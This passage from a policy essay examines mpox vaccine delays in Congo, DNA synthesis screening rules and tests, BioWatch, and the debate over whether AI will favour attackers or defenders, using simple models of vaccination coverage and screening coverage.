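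The guarantees are narrow, however. They cover only the parts of each library that the test programs use, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a type found in few ordinary computers. They also rule out mainly memory errors, which make up roughly seven in ten of the flaws with public CVE records on Anthropic's disclosure page. The rest include flaws that make a program accept a false login or run commands it should refuse. The best-known Glasswing finding, in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify a bank's website. That flaw would not have crashed the program, so a proof that the program never crashes would not have ruled it out.

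Verification could eventually cover rules such as "never accept a forged certificate", but someone must first state each rule precisely, which is harder than specifying that a program must not crash. Developers also need new proofs whenever they change the code, which they can afford only if AI keeps writing proofs cheaply. A proof applies to only one compiled version of a program, so owners who never install that version keep the flaws in their old one.

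## The mpox vaccine that did not reach Congo in time

Unlike the patch that stopped WannaCry, which any hospital could have downloaded, the mpox vaccine was unavailable to clinics in the Democratic Republic of the Congo until September 2024. American regulators had licensed it almost five years earlier, and rich countries had millions of doses in storage.

Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, is a viral disease that spreads mainly through close physical contact. It causes painful sores and can kill, especially small children. The virus is closely related to the smallpox virus, so some smallpox vaccines work against it too.

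### Where the doses were in 2022

The Danish company Bavarian Nordic makes the vaccine and sells it in America as Jynneos. According to the FDA, the American drug regulator, it was originally meant to protect people with weak immune systems, among others, if terrorists attacked with smallpox. HHS, the American health department, has spent $1.94 billion over two decades developing and maintaining it. The FDA licensed it for both smallpox and mpox in September 2019.

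By 2017 about 28 million vaccine doses in the American stockpile had expired, according to Becker's Hospital Review, which cites the *New York Times*. Officials chose to pay for a freeze-dried version with a longer shelf life instead of replacing them. That was a reasonable way to save money if the only danger was smallpox, which nobody had caught since the 1970s. But the new version was still awaiting approval in May 2022, when mpox began to spread around the world, mostly among gay and bisexual men. The stockpile then held about 2,400 usable doses, enough for 1,200 people.

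The United States had bought another 1.1 million finished doses, which were in Denmark. Perrone (2022) reported that Bavarian Nordic could not ship them until the FDA had inspected the plant that filled the vials. The FDA approved the plant on 27 July, 70 days after the first American case, and the approval released 786,000 doses, according to Healio's *FDA OKs Bavarian Nordic's manufacturing facility, increasing monkeypox vaccine supply* (2022). The inspection was a sensible precaution, but the FDA could have done it before anyone needed the doses.

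The US government ordered five million more doses in July 2022, but MLO (2022), a laboratory trade magazine, reported that deliveries would run into 2023. In August the FDA allowed clinics to inject a fifth of a dose into the skin, so one vial could serve up to five people. Even so, only about 22.7% of American men who have sex with men had received a first dose by January 2023, five months after cases peaked, according to *Modeling the 2022 Mpox Outbreak with a Mechanistic Network Model*.

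The shortage in rich countries then ended. Think Global Health, an online magazine that tracked the doses, reports that Bavarian Nordic supplied more than 15 million worldwide during the 2022–23 emergency and that by mid-2023 the American stockpile held seven million vials, while Africa had received no doses outside clinical trials.

### The epidemic in Congo

Congo reported nearly 15,000 suspected mpox cases and about 650 deaths in 2023. The World Health Organization's *Mpox Multi-country external situation report no. 44* (2024) lists 43,862 suspected cases and 1,138 deaths from the start of 2024 to 17 November. *DR Congo reports nearly 54,000 suspected mpox cases this year* (Shi, 2024) gives the health ministry's count by 12 December as 53,860 cases and 1,225 deaths.

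Laboratories had confirmed only 9,513 cases and 43 deaths by mid-November. They had tested about 41% of suspected cases between January and October, and about 46% of those tests were positive, according to WHO's *Mpox Multi-country External Situation Report no. 40* (2024). If the untested patients had mpox at the same rate, about 20,000 of the 43,862 patients had it. Neither count includes people who never reached a clinic.

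Deaths were spread much less evenly across provinces than cases. The supplement to *The multifaceted mpox outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, a preprint, gives suspected cases for each province from January 2024 to August 2025. The 11 provinces where mpox has long been present had 58% of the cases and 94% of the 1,976 deaths. Kinshasa, the capital, had 5% of the cases and 1% of the deaths.

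A new strain, clade Ib, alarmed other countries. Doctors first described it in September 2023 in Kamituga, a mining city in eastern Congo. It passed easily between adults through sexual contact and soon crossed the border. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, declared an emergency on 13 August 2024, and WHO followed the next day.

The first 99,100 doses arrived in Kinshasa on 5 September. By the end of the month Congo had about 265,000 doses from the European Union, the United States and Bavarian Nordic. Vaccination began on 5 October in the eastern city of Goma. The government planned to vaccinate 2.5 million people with 3.5 million doses, according to Xinhua's *Over 14,000 people vaccinated against mpox in DR Congo*. The May 2025 figures in the table come from Gavi (2025), an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries.

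| Date | Doses Congo had received | Doses given | Share of the planned 3.5 million given |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of September 2024 | 265,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Mid-October 2024 | 265,000 | About 14,000 | 0.4% |
| Start of May 2025 | Over 950,000 | Over 500,000 | About 14% |

Supply was a smaller problem for the continent as a whole by the time WHO ended the emergency in September 2025. Africa CDC had asked for ten million doses. More than three million had arrived, but health workers had given just under one million, according to the South African broadcaster eNCA. Nearly half of those went to Kinshasa, where 454,000 people had received a dose by November 2025 (Mbiyavanga, 2025, *How the mpox vaccine has changed lives*).

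### Why the doses took so long

Congo's regulator did not authorise mpox vaccines until 27 June 2024, according to Michigan Public's *First doses of mpox vaccines arrive at the heart of Africa's outbreak* (2024). That was about 16 months after the country declared an epidemic, and the first doses arrived more than 18 months after the declaration. The United States had been ready to donate doses for two years.

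An earlier decision in Kinshasa would have allowed only donations, because Gavi could not buy a vaccine that WHO had not approved. KSL's *Why mpox vaccines are only just arriving in Africa after 2 years* reports that Gavi had up to $500 million to spend, but that WHO did not ask manufacturers for the information it needed for an emergency licence until August 2024. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the organisation had lacked complete data until then and would "not take shortcuts". Think Global Health reports that Bavarian Nordic had submitted safety and effectiveness data in 2023.

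WHO approved the vaccine on 13 September, about a month after asking for the data, according to CBS News' *Mpox vaccines arrive in Congo, but not fast enough*. Within a week, Gavi announced that it would buy 500,000 doses. The review took only about a month, so it does not explain the two-year wait. WHO could have started it during the 2022 emergency, when American and European regulators were already allowing the vaccine's use.

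Donors also set conditions. The United States held its doses while Congo's government settled how to store and handle them, since the vaccine needs freezers for long-term storage. Cold storage was difficult in remote provinces, but researchers had already used the vaccine in Congo. *MVA-BN monkeypox vaccine safety in a clinical trial* describes how 500 people working on a drug trial there received the vaccine from March 2023, and 494 of them got a second dose on schedule. Small deliveries to well-equipped sites would have been possible long before September 2024.

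Under-18s made up about three quarters of Congo's mpox cases, but the Jynneos vaccine was licensed only for adults. Japan had licensed another vaccine, LC16, for children and had promised three million doses. Deliveries stalled for months over who would pay if the vaccine injured someone, and only about 50,000 doses had arrived by early 2025. Health workers also had to learn to use the special two-pronged needle that LC16 requires.

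The great majority of mpox deaths in Congo were in provinces where many of the patients were children. Jynneos could have protected those children directly only if doctors had used it outside its licence, which weakens the claim that quicker donations would have prevented most of the deaths.

Price was probably a smaller obstacle than approval in 2024. In September, UNICEF, the UN children's agency, secured a price of up to $65 a dose. At that price, Congo's 3.5 million doses would cost about $230 million, which Gavi could afford, but Africa CDC's ten million would cost $650 million, more than Gavi had. Two doses would cost several times Congo's annual health spending per person, so the country could hardly have bought the vaccine without donors.

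The lack of testing later hindered the vaccination campaign because it gave priority to people who had been in contact with a patient, and health workers can trace contacts only if they know who is infected. Test supplies ran out in 2024. In early 2025 the American aid freeze disrupted the transport of samples, and fighting around Goma stalled vaccination.

Ordering was slow even after the approvals. Congo's mpox programme needed 162,000 doses to start the campaign in Kinshasa but had about 54,000, which it had set aside for prisons. Bavarian Nordic had a million more ready to ship, and its spokesperson told reporters that it was "simply waiting for Africa to ask", according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site.

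### When vaccination also protects the unvaccinated

A vaccine protects the person who receives it and also the people they would otherwise have infected, so enough vaccination can stop an outbreak before everyone has had a dose.

Suppose that each case infects R other people in an unprotected population. If health workers vaccinate a randomly chosen share c of the population with a vaccine of efficacy e, a share ce of the people whom each case would have infected is now immune. Each case therefore infects R(1 − ce) people. The outbreak shrinks once this number is below one, which happens when

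ce > 1 − 1/R

With R = 2 and an efficacy of 0.8, coverage must exceed 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The same formula gave the 99.8% patch coverage needed to stop a worm that could reach 500 computers. If R is above five, a vaccine with an efficacy of 0.8 cannot stop the spread by itself, even if everyone is vaccinated.

The table starts with 100 cases and covers five rounds of infection. In the Congolese data, people developed symptoms an average of about 20 days after the person who infected them did, so five rounds take about 100 days.

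| Share vaccinated (R = 2, efficacy 0.8) | People each case infects | New cases in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 3,200 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 1,049 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 249 |
| 62.5% | 1.0 | 100 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 33 |

An anti-theft device that is 80% effective and fitted to half of all cars would prevent 40% of thefts if thieves chose cars at random. A vaccine with the same efficacy and coverage cuts infections in the fifth round of an epidemic by 92%, because it prevents some infections in every round and each of those would have led to others. Infections also multiply during a delay, so if R is 2, a campaign that starts 100 days late faces an outbreak 32 times as large.

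WHO estimates that Jynneos is 76% effective after one dose and 82% after two, so an efficacy of 0.8 is realistic for mpox. R was probably lower than two in Congo. *The multifaceted mpox outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* estimates that each case infected up to 1.5 others in newly affected areas. At 1.5, the threshold is about 44% with the single dose that Congo gave.

Enough people might have been willing to be vaccinated. In a survey of 5,226 people in Congo, 61% said they would accept an mpox vaccine (Petrichko, Kindrachuk and colleagues, 2024, *Mpox Vaccine Acceptance, Democratic Republic of the Congo*). That share is enough to stop the spread if R is 1.5, but slightly too low if R is 2. A head nurse in Kinshasa told Mbiyavanga that people came forward because they had seen the disease for themselves.

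The supply never came close to the threshold. The 454,000 people vaccinated in Kinshasa are about 3% of a city of 15 million. Vaccinating that many people at random would have reduced R by little more than 2%. Health workers instead concentrated on hotspots and people at high risk, which reduces spread more per dose because a few people with many partners can cause much of it. But cases were already falling when vaccination began, according to the preprint. *Assessing the impact of vaccination and behavioural change on Mpox transmission*, a modelling paper, cites research that attributes the decline mainly to changes in behaviour.

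Even vaccinating enough people to reach the threshold would not end mpox in the provinces where it has long been present, because people there also catch it from animals. New cases would keep appearing, though each would lead to few others. Unvaccinated people would still be much safer than before.

### BioWatch and the search for an early warning

Doctors can start vaccination or treatment only once somebody notices an outbreak. BioWatch, which the US Department of Homeland Security has run since 2003, samples the air in more than 30 metropolitan areas for microbes that a terrorist might release. It is meant to detect an attack before people fall ill, whereas checks on DNA orders are meant to stop an attacker much earlier.

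BioWatch's samplers draw air through filters. Staff collect the filters by hand and take them to a laboratory, so a warning comes 12 to 36 hours after a release. That would still be useful for a disease that takes several days to cause symptoms, as long as the alarm was believable and the medicines were close by.

Official reviews have questioned whether the system would work. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department lacked reliable information about what the system could detect, and advised against upgrades until it had that information. GAO also counted 149 detections between 2003 and 2014, about one a month, none of which came from an attack. Harmless relatives of dangerous microbes live in soil and can set off the tests. In 2014, after years of work, the department had cancelled an automatic replacement meant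 to cut the delay to under six hours.

The department's inspector general reported in 2021 that BioWatch had collectors in only 22 of the 50 states and routinely tested for six of the 14 biological agents that the government considered threats. As with the airport sensors, real attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm is false, but officials might respond to a BioWatch alarm by giving drugs to a whole city.

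Congo needed more tests and a reliable way of getting samples to laboratories, which would have helped against other diseases too. Air samplers would not have detected mpox, because it mostly spreads by touch.

### How much time the 100 Days Mission would save

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. The first Covid-19 vaccine to complete its trials in a Western country was authorised 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published, so the plan would save up to 226 days.

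The 100 Days Mission would have made little difference in Congo, where the vaccine already existed. For a new disease, its value depends on what happens after authorisation. Congo took 70 days to go from its own approval to the first delivery, another 30 to the first injection, and 308 days in all to use about 14% of the doses it had planned. Adding those 308 days to the 326 it took to authorise a Covid-19 vaccine gives 634. The mission would cut that to 408, about a third less, and most people would still be unprotected at the end.

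Sierra Leone later did better than Congo, after WHO had approved the vaccine and Gavi had begun buying it. It confirmed its first mpox case of the outbreak on 10 January 2025 and started vaccinating on 26 April, 106 days later, according to *From Product Availability to Population Protection*. By 4 August it had vaccinated 62% of its target of 240,000 people. This was a large improvement, but about five rounds of infection can still occur in 106 days.

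A permanent stockpile should remove some of the remaining delay. Gavi, WHO and several other organisations launched one on 27 August 2026, according to WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026). Gavi pays for it and any country can use it, so countries will no longer need to find donors or negotiate a purchase during an outbreak.

Madagascar's outbreak, which began in December 2025, shows how much local work vaccination requires even when there is a stockpile. According to WHO's *Mpox Multi-country external situation report no. 67* (2026), the country had 2,117 confirmed cases by 14 June 2026 and had given one dose to about 79,000 people. Some clinics had run out of vaccine and others had trouble keeping it cold, while 104,230 doses remained available to African and other countries through the international scheme that preceded the stockpile.

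## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening DNA orders can stop an attacker before they have the material to make a pathogen, whereas vaccines and outbreak detection limit a disease that is already spreading. Specialist companies use machines to build synthetic DNA to customers' specifications, and researchers buy it to develop medicines and crops. A company that screens makes two checks before shipping an order. In sequence screening, software compares the order with genetic material known to be dangerous. In customer screening, staff check that buyers are who they claim to be and have a legitimate use for the order. If a concern remains, the company can refuse the order and report it.

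Companies began screening orders voluntarily in the late 2000s. In 2006, a journalist had bought a fragment of a dangerous virus's DNA from a supplier that did not vet the purchase properly, as Mehta and Hopkins (2026) recount in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Members of the main industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), promise to follow a common screening protocol and account for most of the world's synthesis capacity.

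*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an expert estimate that 20% of orders still go unscreened. But an attacker can choose which company to order from, so the share of companies that screen also matters. That share can be much lower than the share of orders screened, because a few large companies fill most orders. Roughly 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. About a third of the companies are in China, a quarter in the United States and a tenth in the EU. By late 2025 only 19 organisations had publicly declared that they followed the American government's screening framework. Others screen without declaring it, so the share of companies that screen is unknown, but it is probably well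 below the estimated 80% of orders that are screened.

### Why careful firms are at a disadvantage

Checking sequences is cheap, and several of the screening tools listed by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security are free. Checking customers costs more, because someone has to look up their publications, employers and any sanctions against them. IFP cites a study in which this cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate.

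Suppose a small company earns $10 on an order from a new customer who never returns. A check that costs $14 would turn that profit into a $4 loss, while one that costs $1.18 would leave almost $9. A competitor that skips the check keeps the whole $10 and ships sooner. It may also win customers who dislike questions about their research. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) describes this last risk. Beal and Alexanian both work for organisations that develop screening tools.

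A company that pays to screen its DNA orders gets little of the benefit. If screening stops an attack, the people who would have fallen ill gain, and if it misses one, investigators may never trace the DNA back to the company. There is also no known case of anyone building a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so companies can easily conclude that the risk is small. Drivers who bought Lojack, a hidden tracker for stolen cars, also got little of the benefit, but they weren't competing for business with drivers who didn't buy it.

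Many DNA companies want the law to require screening. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, asks for the same rules for all companies in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA companies and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

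Hovde and colleagues think DNA synthesis companies that ask for regulation are unlikely to be trying to keep out new competitors, because screening tools are free or cheap and small companies compete on difficult products rather than price. Their interviews suggest that the larger burden is uncertainty about how much screening is enough.

The uncertainty about which sequences are dangerous is partly scientific. An IGSC working group tried to sort a test set of sequences into harmless and potentially dangerous. Its members agreed on 76.4% of them and disagreed on 5.1%, and the other 18.5% were too poorly studied to classify. Beal and Alexanian want regulators to enforce screening only where experts agree, so that a company cannot be fined for a judgement on which responsible people differ.

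### Two tests

In 2023 Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, tested 38 providers by placing suspicious orders, and 36 filled them.

This does not mean that 36 providers had no screening. A company may reasonably ship a worrying sequence to a customer it has good reason to trust, so counting shipments can overstate the number of failures. IFP acknowledges that the method was "hotly debated", but reports that several unpublished studies, designed with industry and government, also found screening inadequate. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes one such project, which planned to vary both the customers and the riskiness of the sequences. This design is better because it can show whether the sequence check or the customer check failed. Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for mandatory screening, funded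 the project.

The second test was of the screening software. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) describes a study led by Microsoft. The researchers used openly available AI design tools to make more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, and checked whether four screening programs would recognise them. One program flagged only 23%.

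The researchers and the software's makers then updated the programs. On average, the updated programs flagged 72% of the altered versions, and 97% of those the researchers judged most likely to work like the original. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, points out that 3% of the most dangerous sequences still got through. The study was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the altered proteins would have been harmful. Most of the versions the updated software missed may not have worked, or the predictions about which would work may have been wrong for some of them.

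The researchers withheld some of their data and methods from the published paper. IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit in Geneva, decides who may see them. Withholding them makes the result harder for outsiders to check, but publishing everything would have helped anyone who wanted to repeat the exercise against a company that had not updated its screening software.

It is unclear how many providers have installed the updated screening programs, because there is no public count. *The Paraphrase Project*, a page by the study's senior author, Eric Horvitz, describes work with four companies. A provider benefits only if it screens orders with one of the updated programs and has installed the new version.

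The orders that 36 companies filled are a more urgent problem than the findings of the *Science* study, which received much more attention. If half of providers screen and their software catches 90% of dangerous orders, 55% of such orders get through. Improving the software to 97% lowers this only to about 52%, while having 80% of providers screen with the old software lowers it to 28%. IFP has the same priorities. Where few companies screen, an attacker does not need AI to get past the software because they can order from a company that doesn't use it.

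### The rules up to December 2026

The United States published voluntary guidance on screening in 2010 and updated it in 2023. In April 2024, a Biden administration framework made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. Researchers with this funding could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they screened orders, but nobody checked the declarations.

The framework's first stage was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Nine days later, on 5 May, President Trump signed an order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order also called for better enforcement and for extending screening to research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens.

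The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. Suppliers to federally funded researchers must use software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to check orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the software and the suppliers. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

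The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It covers only people who take federal money, which leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, although the 2025 order asked for wider coverage. A later president can change the policy. NIST's duties also depend on funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money will arrive in time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

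Two bills in Congress would cover every provider that sells in the United States. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* describes the Senate bill, which Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January. The bill would require companies to screen orders and customers and submit to audits, with fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies. A bipartisan House bill followed on 31 August, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* lists it as still in committee. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress.

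| Place | Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 countries | Export controls | Binding, but a company faces a penalty only if regulators find it shipped dangerous DNA abroad without a licence |
| United States | Policy for federally funded research | Issued, with full force in October 2027 |
| United States | Senate and House bills covering all providers | Not passed |
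| California | 2022 law on gene synthesis purchases by public universities | In force |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 for suppliers and customers | Voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Under negotiation, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |

No place in the table has a law yet that requires every company to screen every order. The EU's proposal comes closest. It would apply to all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU, require member states to audit them, and allow fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The British government made mandatory screening a priority in 2025 but has kept its guidance voluntary. China has the most providers and no national policy, though large Chinese companies such as BGI belong to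 the IGSC.

American rules can still influence companies elsewhere. The United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins argue that suppliers will adopt screening to keep those customers. IFP reports that a German company bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Such a company may screen all its customers once it has the tool, but no rule requires it to, and a company that sells only to private buyers has no reason to start.

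### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make DNA instead of ordering it from a company, so nobody outside the laboratory sees the sequence unless the machine sends it for checking. These machines are still a limited substitute for commercial suppliers, because making gene-length DNA with few errors takes sophisticated chemistry and quality control.

The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines, and the new policy also covers their use. A machine sold under the new policy must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-approved conditions. This protection comes with the machine, as an immobiliser comes with a car.

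Benchtop DNA synthesisers already in laboratories are like cars built before immobilisers became standard. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that they remain open to misuse, since the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it. The funding rule also doesn't cover private buyers of new machines. According to IFP, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. That gap seems cheap to close now, while there are relatively few machines.

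### Whether partial screening only moves orders elsewhere

Sentinel Bio and its partners compared more than 200 points where someone might interrupt the making of a biological weapon, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as DNA orders. Nearly every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen needs synthetic DNA, most suppliers are in a few countries, and an order for DNA reveals far more about a buyer's intentions than an order for pipettes. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, estimated that mandatory screening would bring Britain £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year, which implies costs of about £60 million a year. Screening would still cover its costs if it prevented only 29% as much harm as the analysis assumed, which is reassuring because nobody can measure how likely a deliberate pandemic is.

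That estimate is for mandatory screening. Critics of partial screening argue that a refused customer will go to another company. Beal and Alexanian call this "provider shopping" and conclude that screening has to be universal. IFP disagrees and aims for 80% of companies to screen by 2030, with 90% of them recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, restated these targets the day after the new American policy came out.

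IFP's targets happen to match the coverage of 0.8 and efficacy of 0.9 in the earlier model, which give a 28% chance that a single order to a randomly chosen company succeeds. But an attacker can try again. Let r be the chance that a blocked order ends the whole attempt, because the police investigate or the attacker takes fright. The attacker then eventually succeeds with probability

(1 − ce) ÷ (1 − ce(1 − r))

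| Share of companies that screen | One order succeeds | Repeated orders succeed, if half of refusals end the attempt | Repeated orders succeed, if refusals have no consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 95% | 100% |
| 20% | 82% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% | 100% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% | 100% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% | 100% |

The critics are right about the last column. If an attacker loses nothing when an order is refused, screening only delays the attack, whatever the coverage. The results in that column would be only slightly better if a persistent attacker ran out of time or money.

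Reporting lowers an attacker's chance of success by making each refusal more likely to end the attempt. At 80% coverage, an attacker succeeds about 80% of the time if one refusal in ten ends the attempt, and 44% of the time if half do. The duty to report suspicious orders may therefore matter as much as the number of companies that screen. Under the new American policy, the verified software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which is a clear improvement on companies declining orders without reporting them.

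IFP's model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, also accounts for attackers who try again. In that model, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and the gains grow quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%. The gains also grow with coverage in the simpler calculation here, where raising coverage from 10% to 20% cuts an attacker's chance of success by about five percentage points and raising it from 80% to 90% cuts it by about 12. But those gains grow smoothly, with no threshold at 50% or 60%, so the sharper increase in IFP's model probably depends on its assumptions about which attackers screening would deter.

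IFP's estimate also depends on attackers not knowing which companies screen. IFP compares screening to the hidden Lojack transmitters. The comparison fits an attacker who has to approach several companies, because each additional company raises the risk of reaching one that screens, just as each additional theft raises a car thief's risk of taking a car with a transmitter.

The new American policy reduces attackers' uncertainty about which companies screen. As CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains, the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, because researchers need to know where they may buy. Some companies missing from the list may still screen, but attackers can use it to narrow their search for one that doesn't. An attacker who finds one such company willing to sell to them can buy the DNA no matter how many other companies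 screen. A law that covered every supplier in a country would remove this problem there, because attackers would have to assume that any of those companies might screen.

Attackers could also avoid synthetic DNA. Gronvall pointed out that scientists can modify organisms without building DNA from scratch, and that the policy does not address those methods. She considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals. Vaccines and hospitals would help against natural outbreaks as well as attackers who never order DNA.

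## Will defences keep pace with AI-enabled attacks?

AI can help people break into computers, and perhaps build pathogens, but it can also help others find software flaws, screen DNA orders and design vaccines. Researchers, AI companies and governments disagree about which effect will be larger, mostly because they disagree about who will put the defences in place and how soon. People who think society can live with widely available AI often cite DNA screening, because it acts at a late step of an attack and works regardless of which AI model, if any, the attacker used.

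### Strengthening defences instead of restricting AI

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, want governments to strengthen society's defences rather than try to stop powerful AI from spreading. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks the risks justify extraordinary limits on what AI companies may release.

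A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, so inspectors have something to track. AI has no such bottleneck, because its core techniques are public and rivals match the best models within months. A government trying to stop AI from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, then online access to other models, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers. Even then, a single discovery that made models much cheaper to train could make these restrictions ineffective.

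Kapoor and Narayanan point out that society has adapted to a similar danger before. Internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and nobody responded by restricting computers. Software makers paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their code automatically, and improved browsers, operating systems and patching. Anyone could download some of the automatic testing tools, which found flaws on a scale no person could match. But the tools mostly helped defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing.

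In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe adds that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. He also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI, since a skilled team can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means. Mozilla is more optimistic still. After using AI to fix a large batch of flaws in the Firefox browser, it wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

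Mozilla is an unusually favourable case, because it writes its own code and its browser updates itself. Most defenders depend on patches written by others, and in Verizon's data, organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws known to be under attack. Saxe's point about numbers is also weaker than it sounds, because a thousand hospitals, each with its own security team, do not combine into one large defence, and an attacker needs to breach only the weakest one.

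Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and they say attackers can adopt AI faster than large organisations can. They describe the American government's record on strengthening defences as underwhelming. Restricting a few AI companies takes one presidential order, while better defences need legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Their position assumes that somebody will pay to defend the organisations at risk, but their own account of the government's record is a reason to doubt that.

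Other advocates of adaptation have tried to say more exactly what it includes. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define it as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. They describe a cycle in which society avoids some harmful uses, withstands others and repairs the damage from the rest. In the terms used for drones and car theft, these steps act on different parts of one product:

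expected harm = number of attacks × chance that an attack succeeds × damage from each success

Cutting each of the three factors by 30% leaves 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, of the original harm, so three mediocre measures can do as much as one very good one. The framework helps identify measures that people forget, such as backups that let a hospital restore its records, but it does not show that anyone will adopt them in time.

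Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, puts more weight on invention. He argues for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that favour the defender, including vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. An air filter removes pathogens whether or not anyone has identified them, and nobody has to decide which users to trust with it. Defensive acceleration shortens the wait for a countermeasure to be invented, but it does less to shorten the delay in deploying one. That delay was the larger problem in Congo, where the mpox vaccine arrived almost five years after American regulators had licensed it.

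### Why biology may favour attackers

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology". He argues that a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. He is more hopeful about software, where he thinks defence could keep up with enough investment.

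The way epidemics grow supports Amodei's view that biology favours attackers, because infections multiply while a response is delayed. By contrast, a hospital that installs a software patch 100 days late is at risk for longer, but the patch still protects it fully from then on. Amodei allows that future technology could shift the balance in biology towards defence. Buterin's air filters would be an example, since a filter that is already running has no delay. But equipping enough buildings would take years, so the work would have to start well before an attack.

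The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, concludes that it is uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. This is a reasonable judgement about the overall balance, but it can mislead. Even if attackers and defenders benefit about equally overall, large software companies could become much safer while small clinics become much less safe.

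### Doubts about a single balance

Some critics deny that there is a single offence-defence balance. The political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann argued in 1998 that the balance is a ratio of costs for a particular pair of states, and that it depends on the attacker's aims, geography and the weapons used. Ukraine's cheap interceptors had a large cost advantage over propeller-driven drones but were too slow for jet-powered ones, so the balance changed within months in the same war. The claim that AI favours defence is therefore too vague to be true or false unless the attacker, target and method are specified.

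A stronger defence against one opponent can increase the danger from another. A state that could vaccinate its whole population against a disease would have less reason to fear releasing it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union answered missile defences with decoys and with missiles that carried several warheads.

Rival states may also both find attack cheaper than defence. Suppose country A must spend $2 on attack to overcome every $1 that country B spends on defence, but $5 on defence to counter every $1 that B spends on attack. A is at a disadvantage either way, but less so if it strikes first. A small improvement in A's defences would not change this.

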